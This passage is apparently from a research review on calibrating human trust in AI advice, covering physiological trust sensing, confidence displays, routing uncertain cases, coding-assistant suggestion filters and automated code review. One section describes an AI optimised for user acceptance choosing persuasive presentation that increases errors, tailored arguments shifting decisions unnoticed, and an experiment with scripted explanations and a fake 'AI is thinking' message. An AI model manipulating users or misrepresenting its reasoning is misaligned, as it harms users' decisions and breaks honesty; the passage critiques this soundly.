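More recent work adds signals from the body. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature of 40 people as they read health information. Their models distinguished high from low reported trust with 73% accuracy, where guessing would be right about half the time, and explained 35% of the variation in exact trust scores. The researchers tested each model on a person it had not been trained on, which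 is a demanding test because these signals differ so much between people.

These figures look somewhat better than Srinivasan and Thomason's, but the tasks are too different to compare the results directly. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study read finished texts and had no decision to make or advice to reject. The trust questionnaire was also on the screen beside the text, so some of the recorded eye movements may have come from participants filling it in.

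*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (Shamszare and Choudhury, 2025) comes closer to a real-time warning. Participants used an app for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder that offered recommendations from an AI and from a human. A model used facial video and skin conductance to predict which recommendation a person would choose. It was 83% accurate with data from three to six seconds before the decision and 75% accurate with data from the final three seconds.

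The test set had only 12 decisions, so 83% means ten correct predictions. Always guessing that the person would choose the AI would have been right eight times. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%. For the earlier period, facial video alone also gave 83% accuracy. The model predicts only whose recommendation a person will choose, not whether that choice is a mistake.

Other studies measure brain activity. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) studied trust in music recommendations and found that brain waves and pupil size were related to the system's accuracy and to how far each song differed from what the listener expected. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) studies human-AI teams with brain-computer interfaces. Such measurements may help explain how trust forms, but wearing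 a headset that records brain activity is a heavy burden, and its advantage over occasionally asking users about their trust is unproven.

The studies that found benefits from adapting support to people's trust asked them directly how much they trusted the AI. No published experiment covered here has shown that people make better decisions when support is chosen using trust estimated from gaze, physiology or past results.

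### The risk of manipulation

A system that can detect when someone is about to reject its advice could help them reconsider or pressure them into accepting it. Which it does may depend only on the goal its designers set. Suppose a user disagrees with the system on a yes-or-no question, and the system is right in 70% of such cases. It can present its advice persuasively or even-handedly.

| | Persuasive | Balanced |
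|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice accepted** | 90% | 80% |
| **Wrong advice accepted** | 70% | 30% |
| **All advice accepted** | 84% | 65% |
| **Correct final decisions** | 72% | 77% |

A bandit rewarded for correct decisions would learn to choose the balanced presentation. If a company rewarded it for user acceptance instead, the bandit would choose the persuasive presentation and users would make more mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason note that companies may also have reasons to care more about one kind of error. For instance, a company that makes medical AI might worry most about over-reliance because the company could be held liable.

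People may not notice the influence of arguments tailored to them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tailored its arguments to some participants' circumstances but kept its recommendation and evidence the same. Tailoring raised the rate of reconsideration from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's recommendation. But tailoring had no detectable effect on seven ratings of the AI, including its perceived correctness and how much participants trusted it. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore miss a large change in its users' decisions.

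The most common proposal is to tell users what the system is doing. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend disclosing that an AI is modelling the user's trust, and they oppose misrepresenting the AI's beliefs. Their own experiments didn't fully meet this standard. To get supporting explanations, they asked GPT-4o to argue convincingly for an answer even if it didn't believe it, and they showed an "AI is thinking" message when no extra reasoning was taking place. These choices let them control what participants saw, but a real product should not copy them. The Llama version is a better example to follow because its explanations came from the reasoning that led to the answer shown.

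*Annie, Are You Okay?* also suggests that disclosure may not be enough. It recommends showing users the AI's goals and its use of personal information, giving them control over personalisation, and measuring changes in their decisions as well as their opinions of the AI. These measurements should separate correct advice from wrong advice, because an intervention that makes people accept more of both is mainly persuading them.

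Bhatt and colleagues worry about a different abuse, in which an organisation uses a learned policy to monitor people or deny them access to a model. They call for explicit consent to the use of personal data and say users may be owed a reason when the system withholds support. They also suggest milder options than blocking access, such as the reveal button discussed earlier.

Consent matters even more for bodily signals. Users can decline to answer a question about trust or give a misleading answer, but they have little control over their pupils or skin conductance. The same recordings could also reveal stress or fatigue to an employer. Until these signals prove clearly better than asking, a short optional question is the safer choice, and it lets users see what information the system has about their trust.

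## Experiments on how people respond to a reliability signal

A correct indicator helps only if people act on it. The simplest signal is the AI's own confidence. An early experiment found that showing people this confidence can make their trust more sensible without making their decisions more accurate.

### Displayed confidence

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw information from the AI, and then chose whether to submit their answer or the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as 8 times out of 10. The confidence was well calibrated, and the researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%. The AI was right in 75%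 of cases and the participants in 65%.

Participants who didn't see the AI's confidence chose its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it chose the AI's answer much more often when confidence was above 80%. Their trust therefore followed the AI's reliability more closely, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the same cases were hard for both the participants and the AI. They seldom disagreed at high confidence, and at low confidence the participants' answers were no better than the AI's. The AI was more accurate than the participants at every confidence level. On a yes-or-no question, whoever is more accurate is also right in most disagreements. If the AI is right in 55 of 100 low-confidence cases and the person in 52, the AI must be right in three more disagreements than the person. Someone judging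 only by the AI's confidence should therefore accept its answer even at 55%. Doubting the AI more at low confidence could raise accuracy here only if people could also tell which low-confidence answers were wrong.

The researchers told some participants that the AI lacked one important fact, the person's marital status, which the participants could see. This didn't significantly change how often they chose the AI's answer. The experiment also tested explanations, but with only nine people, which is too few to settle whether explanations help.

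A later paper, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), found a weaker response to confidence when people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. Higher confidence made participants think the model was more likely to be right, but didn't reliably make them follow it. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they had observed mattered more, even though they had observed only a few cases. The results may differ from those of Zhang and colleagues because Rechkemmer and Yin varied the level of confidence between groups, which gave participants less opportunity to compare a confident prediction with a doubtful one.

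Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of this uncertainty, explanations of the AI's verdict, and no explanation. The three groups reported similar confidence in their decisions and similar reliance on the AI, though their behaviour could still have differed.

Another approach is to adjust the displayed probability for how people interpret it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) first calibrated a model's confidence and then adjusted it using prospect theory, which describes how people give probabilities more or less weight than they should. This improved decisions. If people treat 90% as though it were 80%, for example, a system could convey 90% by displaying a higher number. But the displayed number would then differ from the model's calibrated confidence, so it would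 mislead anyone who took it literally.

### Accuracy on similar past cases

A system can also show how often the AI was right in past cases like the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for medicine. It argues that, in a study of 272 people, showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, whereas showing its overall accuracy did not. The participants were members of the public predicting incomes, not physicians.

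In an experiment reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), an AI predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 and was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted similar people into groups, and participants saw the share of the group that person belonged to for whom the AI had been right. The tree was a weak indicator of the AI's correctness. It was 66% accurate on data with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, where guessing would give 50%.

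Participants made ten practice predictions and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, with the right answer shown after each one.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and confidence | **82.5%** |
| AI's answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups were significantly more accurate than people without AI. People who saw the similar-case signal got only one more answer right in 40 than people who saw the AI's answer alone, and ordinary confidence did at least as well. The experiment couldn't properly compare these two signals, because the researchers picked cases where both were above 80% or both were below. They also arranged for the signals to be low for half of the AI's eight mistakes, so the results don't show how much the tree would help on ordinary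 cases.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from participants accepting correct advice more often. Both signals roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with the AI when it was right, but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with it when it was wrong. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, which also used income predictions, the benefit came from less over-reliance, so the same kind of signal can reduce different errors in different settings. However, Behzad and colleagues did not record participants' initial answers, and some of the agreement would have occurred without the AI.

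The signal can also be a description in words. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) told people which groups of cases an AI tended to get wrong. For one of these groups, people could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart on their own but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's predictions. Describing the AI's weakness prevented this. But part of the overall gain came from cases with no description, where people relied on the AI more. Warning people about some cases may therefore also increase their trust in the AI on the rest.

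### Explanations and probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities, which indicate how far to trust an answer, with explanations, which let people check it. The comparison used verbal logic questions from the American law-school admission test and visual puzzles. The 20 students in each group answered ten questions, of which the AI got six right and four wrong. The table shows how often participants accepted the AI's correct answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the right one, which the paper calls error recovery.

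| Task and support | Correct AI answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | **72.5%** |
| Logic, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

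On the puzzles, participants recovered from 30 of 80 wrong answers with probabilities and 13 of 80 with explanations, but the test across all the groups with AI support narrowly missed significance (p = .055). Accuracy didn't differ significantly between those groups either. On the logic questions, the AI's explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than any other support, and only the group that received them beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%.

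One possible reason is that people can compare a verbal argument directly with the text of a logic question, but have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. The quality of the signals also differed. On the logic questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities were of little use as warnings. On the puzzles, the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a smaller network trained on such puzzles. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the form of support from the effect of the quality of its information.

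The probabilities also covered every possible answer, so participants could see which alternative the AI rated most likely. This may have helped them find the right answer as well as doubt the wrong one.

Cohen and colleagues also tested 27 people in stages. Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer, and stayed about the same (48.8%) when they then saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Srinivasan and Thomason adapted explanations to the user's trust, but these results suggest that the type of question matters too.

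### Sending uncertain cases to people

A system can also use the probabilities to choose who decides, instead of showing them. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top probability was much higher than the next, and the participant had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the participants themselves.

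Routing by confidence helped much less in a larger test. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions covered science, reading comprehension, fact-finding and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. The AI was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, and the majority vote of the people who answered each question was right on 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing could have reached about 78%. The best rule based on confidence reached 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain of 0.4 percentage points from chance.

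The researchers examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI answered 37.7% of them correctly, while individual people without help answered only 28.4% correctly. Sending each of these questions to one unaided person would therefore have lowered accuracy on them by about nine percentage points. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the questions on which the AI had low confidence were also hard for people.

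Another group saw the AI's two most likely answers to each of these questions, with a short explanation of both.

| | Unaided people | People shown two answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right (46 questions)** | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = .006) |
| **AI wrong (76 questions)** | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = .213) |
| **All 122 questions** | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

The display helped people accept correct answers but gave no significant help when the AI was wrong. People adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, about 22% of the suggestions they adopted were correct, presumably because the AI's second choice was sometimes right. People who rejected the suggestions did slightly better, answering correctly 28.9% of the time. Participants also tended to favour the first suggestion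 when the second was correct.

This is a serious problem for routing, which sends uncertain cases to a person to get a judgment that doesn't repeat the AI's mistakes. A person who sees the AI's suggestions first loses much of that independence. Accuracy on the 122 questions was 38.3% with the display and 37.7% for the AI alone, so an organisation could pay for human review and get almost the same accuracy as before. Its records would still show that a person made each decision. A safer design would collect the person's answer before showing any suggestions, as Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking rule does.

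An independent answer is useful only if the system can identify when to prefer it. Always making the best choice between the AI's answer and the majority answer of unaided people would have given the right answer on 53.3% of the 122 questions. When Xu and colleagues analysed individual answers to these questions, rules that also used people's confidence beat the AI alone, but the advantage wasn't significant for majority answers. This further supports estimating relative accuracy instead of relying on AI confidence alone.

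Confidence was least useful when the AI had to judge whether another AI was behaving suspiciously, a task where oversight might matter most. On this task, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In one set of transcripts, the AI was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining highly confident, so a rule that sent low-confidence answers to a person would have caught few of those errors. Recalibration can't fix this, because the scores contain no information about which answers are wrong.

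Other features, such as the type of threat, might work better. In another set of transcripts, people noticed conversational manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI detected technical threats like suspicious links. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in a small number of cases. If it holds more widely, an indicator that could recognise the type of threat could route each transcript to people or to the AI accordingly.

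### Experienced teams and feedback

The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* relied on AI much more successfully without a learned indicator. The study followed 23 experienced players through 24 matches and recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw their two AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. Even a perfect choice between the two AIs would have been right 77.6% of the time. The paper reports over-reliance of 1.7% and under-reliance of 3.9%.

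The players saw each AI's confidence, but this can't explain their success. When the team and an AI disagreed, choosing the answer by confidence was about as accurate as choosing at random. Teams cited confidence as the reason for only 2.2% of their revisions.

Discussing each question, knowing the subject well, and being able to compare two AIs also helped the teams. In about half of the decisions, they had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. They also learned from experience. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

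A learned indicator could still have prevented some errors. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other AI gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. An indicator trained on past matches could estimate how likely an answer was to be correct when an AI agreed with the team. In another part of the game, teams could silence an AI before it lost them points. They gained 79% of the possible benefit, but usually acted too late.

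People seem to need feedback to learn which assistants to rely on. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received feedback after each conversation came to rely differently on helpful and unhelpful assistants. A second experiment recruited 144 students and gave them no feedback, and their reliance on the assistants didn't change systematically over time. Their ratings of the assistants reflected some awareness of the difference, but their behaviour did not.

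People can learn to use even a badly calibrated signal if they get feedback. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) saw only an AI's confidence and predicted whether its answer was right. Over repeated trials, they learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident, one that was underconfident, and one whose higher confidence meant lower accuracy. A stable bias in an indicator may do little harm if users soon find out whether the AI was right. Doctors and judges often wait months for an outcome or never learn it, so they depend much more on the displayed number being correct. Zhang et al. and Behzad et al. gave feedback after every case, which may make their signals look more useful than they would be when feedback is late or missing.

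### Advice and "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required participants to answer, but in real work people can often decline. A doctor who doesn't know can order another test or ask a colleague. Marcoccia and colleagues found that wrong AI advice makes people much less willing to decline. Their questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform.

In one of their five experiments, the advice appeared automatically. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything by declining to answer. The table below shows their responses, with the wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

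| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| **Advice shown automatically** | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The average loss per question rose from 0.7 cents to 6.5 cents. With no money at stake, the share who declined fell even further, from 35% to 1%. When people had to request the advice, having money at stake made them request it less often and answer more accurately.

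This kind of harm doesn't show up in the two-part measure of appropriate reliance, because a person who would otherwise have said "I don't know" had no correct initial answer to give up. Experiments should therefore let people decline to answer, and should record how often they do.

The option to decline also changes when someone should follow the AI. In the earlier example of a difficult skin condition, the physician's best choice was the AI's answer, although it had only a 40% chance of being right. But if a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and declining scores 0, following the AI scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the physician should decline.

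Showing doubtful advice with a clear warning, instead of hiding it, might preserve people's willingness to decline, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test advice that is usually right. Such advice would still make people decline less often, but many of them would be better off as a result.

### Over-reliance on the indicator

A wrong indicator may lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Behzad and colleagues could measure this directly because the signal was misleadingly high for half of the AI's mistakes. The table shows how much each signal multiplied people's odds of agreeing with the AI, compared with seeing only its answer.

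| | Accuracy on similar cases | AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | × 2.2 | × 2.1 |
| **AI wrong, signal low** | × 0.55 | × 0.61 |
| **AI wrong, signal high** | × 1.9 | × 2.8 |

Suppose someone who sees no signal would accept a wrong answer 70% of the time. The similar-case signal would lower this to about 56% when correctly low and raise it to about 81% when misleadingly high. With AI confidence, the figures would be 59% and 87%.

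A signal therefore reduces over-reliance only if it is low for a substantial share of the AI's mistakes. For the person in this example, the similar-case signal would have to be low for at least 45% of the mistakes, and confidence would have to be low for at least 59%. Below those levels, the false reassurance would outweigh the correct warnings.

Gurney and colleagues describe the similar-case signal as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't show that it was better than no signal, since people in those cases were significantly more likely to follow the AI when they saw a signal. The similar-case signal did less harm than the AI confidence signal, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

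This kind of harm can go unnoticed when average accuracy rises. In the earlier 100-case example, the person and the AI disagree in 30 cases, and the imperfect indicator picks the right party in 24 of them. Suppose the person follows the indicator 90% of the time.

| | Cases | Right without the indicator | Right with the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person and AI agree** | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| **Indicator correct** | 24 | 15.2 | 21.6 |
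| **Indicator wrong** | 6 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | 100 | 79 | 82.2 |

The indicator adds about three correct answers overall. But in the six cases where it is wrong, the person's accuracy falls from 63% to 10%. If those cases mostly involve one group of patients, that group could be worse off even though average accuracy has improved. To detect this, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the AI's answers without the indicator, and should report results separately for cases where the indicator was right and cases where it was wrong.

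## Evidence from deployed coding assistants

Coding assistants use learned advising policies far more often than any experiment described so far. As a programmer types, the assistant predicts the next piece of code and shows it in the editor, where the programmer can press Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reported that the code editor Cursor handled over 400 million requests for such predictions a day. Programmers would not want most predictions, so assistants need a way to decide when to show nothing.

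The models that make this decision mostly estimate whether the programmer *will* accept a suggestion, which is much easier to learn than whether the programmer *should*, as a trust indicator would estimate.

### How a suggestion filter works

A suggestion filter predicts how likely a programmer is to accept a suggestion, and the assistant hides suggestions that score below a threshold. The prediction is based on features of the code, the cursor position and the programmer's recent behaviour, such as typing speed and whether they accepted the previous suggestion. An early version of GitHub Copilot used logistic regression with 11 features and showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues base their description of this filter on an outsider's analysis of Copilot's code, and only guess that GitHub trained it to predict acceptance.

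Mozannar and others developed a two-stage filter in *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2024), using records from 535 programmers. Before the assistant generates a suggestion, the first stage uses the context to estimate the chance that the programmer will accept it. If the chance is low, the assistant generates nothing, which saves computation. Otherwise, it generates a suggestion, and the second stage estimates the chance again using both the context and the suggestion. The estimate might fall from 50% to 10% once the suggestion is included.

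In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report a replay test in which this filter could avoid generating 13% of suggestions and hide 25% of the rest. Programmers would have rejected 95% of the hidden suggestions. If programmers accept about 27.5% of suggestions, as Copilot users did in 2022, the second stage would hide roughly a third of the suggestions they reject and 5% of those they accept.

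De Moor and colleagues tested similar models live in JetBrains editors. Their "trigger" determines whether to generate a suggestion, using about 120 features, and their "filter" determines whether to show it, using a few hundred more. The filter tests had 157 to 278 users each, and the trigger test had 3,511. Both groups in the trigger test already had a filter.

| Change compared with no such model | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
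|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance rate** | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| **Cancellation rate** | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| **Share of code that came from suggestions** | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |

*Not statistically significant.

The large rises in acceptance rate are less impressive than they look, because hiding suggestions that programmers rarely accept raises the rate automatically. Suppose programmers accept 31 of every 100 suggestions, about the usual rate at JetBrains. If a filter hides 35, including three they would have accepted, they accept 28 of the remaining 65. The acceptance rate rises from 31% to 43%, even though they accept three fewer suggestions. The benefit is 32 fewer unwanted suggestions to read.

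In the trigger test, the trigger blocked about 20% of requests, but generated suggestions per user fell by only 13.8%, an effect that a replay test would have missed. De Moor and colleagues think programmers changed how they worked, which created more occasions for a suggestion.

A filter for code suggestions may not need to read the code. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, trained one on editing behaviour alone, such as pauses, undo commands and switches between files. After they introduced it, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2% and requests fell by about 35%. But removing 35% of suggestions could have raised the rate to only 28.3%, even if programmers would have rejected all of them. Something else must also have changed between the two periods, which is quite possible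 in a before-and-after comparison with nine active users.

### Learning when to show nothing

Cursor went further and trained the model that writes the suggestions to decide when to make one. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple reward:

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This resembles the earlier rule for when to follow an AI, but it uses the chance that the programmer accepts the answer instead of the chance that the answer is right. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other parts of the code.

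The training method, called policy gradient, lets the model vary its behaviour and then makes the choices that earned higher rewards more likely. It needs users' responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version would give a misleading estimate of how to improve the current one. Cursor therefore repeatedly releases a new version, collects responses and trains again. Releasing each version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

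The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). As with the JetBrains filter, the main gain seems to have been fewer interruptions.

GitHub's results for Copilot's next-edit suggestions follow the same pattern. GitHub compared each 2025 release with the version then in use. The last column shows the product of the changes in the first two.

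| Release | Rate of showing suggestions | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding by users | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **April** | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| **May** | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| **November** | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

Only the April release led programmers to accept substantially more. After complaints that the feature made suggestions too eagerly, GitHub toned it down in the May release, partly by training on more examples in which the right action was to leave the code alone.

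GitHub also used a different reward from Cursor's. A large reasoning model graded each suggested edit against written criteria, which GitHub revised as it found new kinds of unhelpful edit. This reward can penalise a bad edit that programmers would have accepted, if the grader detects the problem.

### Why acceptance is a poor substitute for correctness

Acceptance is attractive as a training signal because it arrives within seconds, whereas a bug may take months to appear. But programmers can accept incorrect code and reject correct code. The invented figures below show what a filter with a 25% threshold would do if it predicted acceptance perfectly.

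| Suggestion | Correct? | Chance of acceptance | Filter's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, familiar code | Yes | 50% | Show |
| Long code that is hard to check | Yes | 15% | Hide |
| Obvious mistake | No | 5% | Hide |
| Plausible-looking mistake | No | 40% | Show |

The filter removes the obvious mistake, which the programmer would nearly always have caught anyway, but leaves the plausible one, where a warning would have been useful. It also hides correct code because checking it takes effort. Better predictions of acceptance can't solve this problem, since the predictions here are already perfect.

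Real acceptance data also reflect much besides code quality. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that suggestions tended to be accepted more often when the developer or project had a history of accepting more of them, and that acceptance was associated with older versions of the editor. A filter could use these patterns to predict acceptance well without learning anything about whether a suggestion works. De Moor and colleagues looked at cases their models got wrong and found that the programmer's choice was often a matter of personal taste.

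The way an assistant presents code also affects how users respond to it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a randomised test of showing the first part of a suggestion as soon as it is ready, instead of waiting for the whole. Without this feature, users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions from the same model. In another test, Copilot stopped repeating ignored suggestions in a different format. Dismissals fell by 22.4%, with no significant change in how much code users accepted or kept. A model trained on acceptances and dismissals would learn these presentation effects along with any information about quality.

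Mozannar and others found that using acceptance as a reward could lead to lower-quality suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so GitHub began to measure how many accepted characters users kept.

This second measure can reveal problems that acceptance counts miss. When Copilot's engineers replaced two models with a single one, the number of accepted suggestions per user did not change significantly (+2.9%). But the number of accepted characters still in place fell by 13.3% after 30 seconds and by 11.6% after five minutes. Shorter suggestions could explain the drop, because the measure counts characters rather than the share of each suggestion that survives. With changes to how the editor displayed suggestions, the drops shrank to 3.3% and 2.4% and were no longer significant.

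Five minutes is long enough for a programmer to delete code they accepted by mistake, but many bugs appear only when someone runs the program with unusual data. Cursor has since applied online learning to its coding agent and tracks whether the agent's edits persist in the codebase. One update raised persistence by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These signals indicate correctness better than a press of the Tab key does, though code can also persist because nobody has tested it.

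Developers could directly check whether suggestions with high predicted acceptance are more often correct by running automated tests on suggestions at every score level, including those the filter would hide. If many high-scoring suggestions were wrong, developers could train a second model on the test results and require suggestions to pass both models. None of these accounts of deployed filters reports such a check.

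### What happens to accepted code later

Public code repositories provide a longer record. Programmers and AI agents submit changes as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. Researchers can then follow each merged line until someone changes it.

*Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects. Agents' code was not modified sooner than human code in the same projects. When every pull request counted equally, people or agents modified the agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than human lines.

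Other researchers have reached different conclusions, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined why in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They analysed one set of lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count by line or by pull request. Code from human-supervised agents, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that Devin's code was modified sooner. When the analysis allowed for similarities within a project, only three did, no more than chance would produce. Allowing for these similarities matters because a single commit (a saved set of changes) can rewrite hundreds of lines at once.

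Even a reliable survival figure would not measure the error rate, because people change working code to add features, and faulty code can survive in a file that nobody uses. Researchers therefore try to identify which changes fix bugs, often by searching commit messages for words such as "fix". Rahman and colleagues compared such keyword searches with human labels for 618 commits. Agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about as high as two people labelling the same commits. Xia and Miller had found that agents' code needed more corrective maintenance than human code, but in Rahman and colleagues' data this result depended on which method they used to classify the changes.

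Reverts, in which someone undoes a whole change, are a clearer sign of trouble. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted commits by the agent Claude Code 32% less often than human commits. But this may be because agents and people do different work. About 55% of Claude Code's commits mentioned a bug fix, 1.32 times the human share, and a small fix may be less likely to need reverting than a new feature.

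These comparisons weaken the claim that AI-written code is generally disposable, but they help much less with deciding which pieces of it to trust. *Will It Survive?* comes closer by predicting which of the agents' code will change, and finds that a file's size and recent activity are better predictors than the words and symbols in the code. Those predictors could reflect how often a file is edited more than how faulty the new code is. The data also cover only merged code, so, as with the loan records described earlier, nobody observes how the rejected changes would have turned out.

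### Predicting which changes need review

An agent can now submit a change that spans many files, and reviewers can't read everything closely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large public dataset received no review, and that other AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who favoured deciding which changes to take forward based on each change's evidence, scope, ownership and risk, not on whether an AI wrote it.

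*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts, before anyone reads a pull request, whether it will be in the top 20% by number of reviews and comments. The model was trained on agents' pull requests from the same public collection, with features such as the number of changed lines, the file types and whether the description includes a plan. The 20% of pull requests that the model scored highest included 69% of those that ended up in the top 20%.

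On later pull requests, the model ranked a high-effort one above an ordinary one about 96% of the time. Size alone achieved 93%, so most of the model's accuracy came from the fact that big changes take longer to review. On projects absent from the training data, the full model fell to 83% and size alone to 65%, so the other features help most on unfamiliar projects.

The target is a weak substitute for risk. A pull request can get few comments because it is simple or because nobody looked at it, and 28.3% of the pull requests in the data were merged within a minute. A dangerous change merged unread would count as low effort. A maintainer could use the score to plan their time, but a low score is not a reason to skip the review.

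Meta uses a more suitable target. Its Diff Risk Score predicts whether a change will cause harm, mainly a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how a system called RADAR uses the score to route changes. An AI-written change can go live without human review only if it passes three checks:

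1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and require the change to come from an approved source. For one major class of AI-written changes, the set of instructions that produced them must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days.
2. The risk score must be low enough. Instructions with a strong safety record qualify if the change is in the safest 50%, and most others only if it is in the safest 20%.
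3. A language model reads the code and must find no sign of risk, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Changes that fail go to a human reviewer. Those that pass wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them. By default, human-written changes must score in the safest 5%.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. RADAR selected changes that were already likely to be safe, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do.

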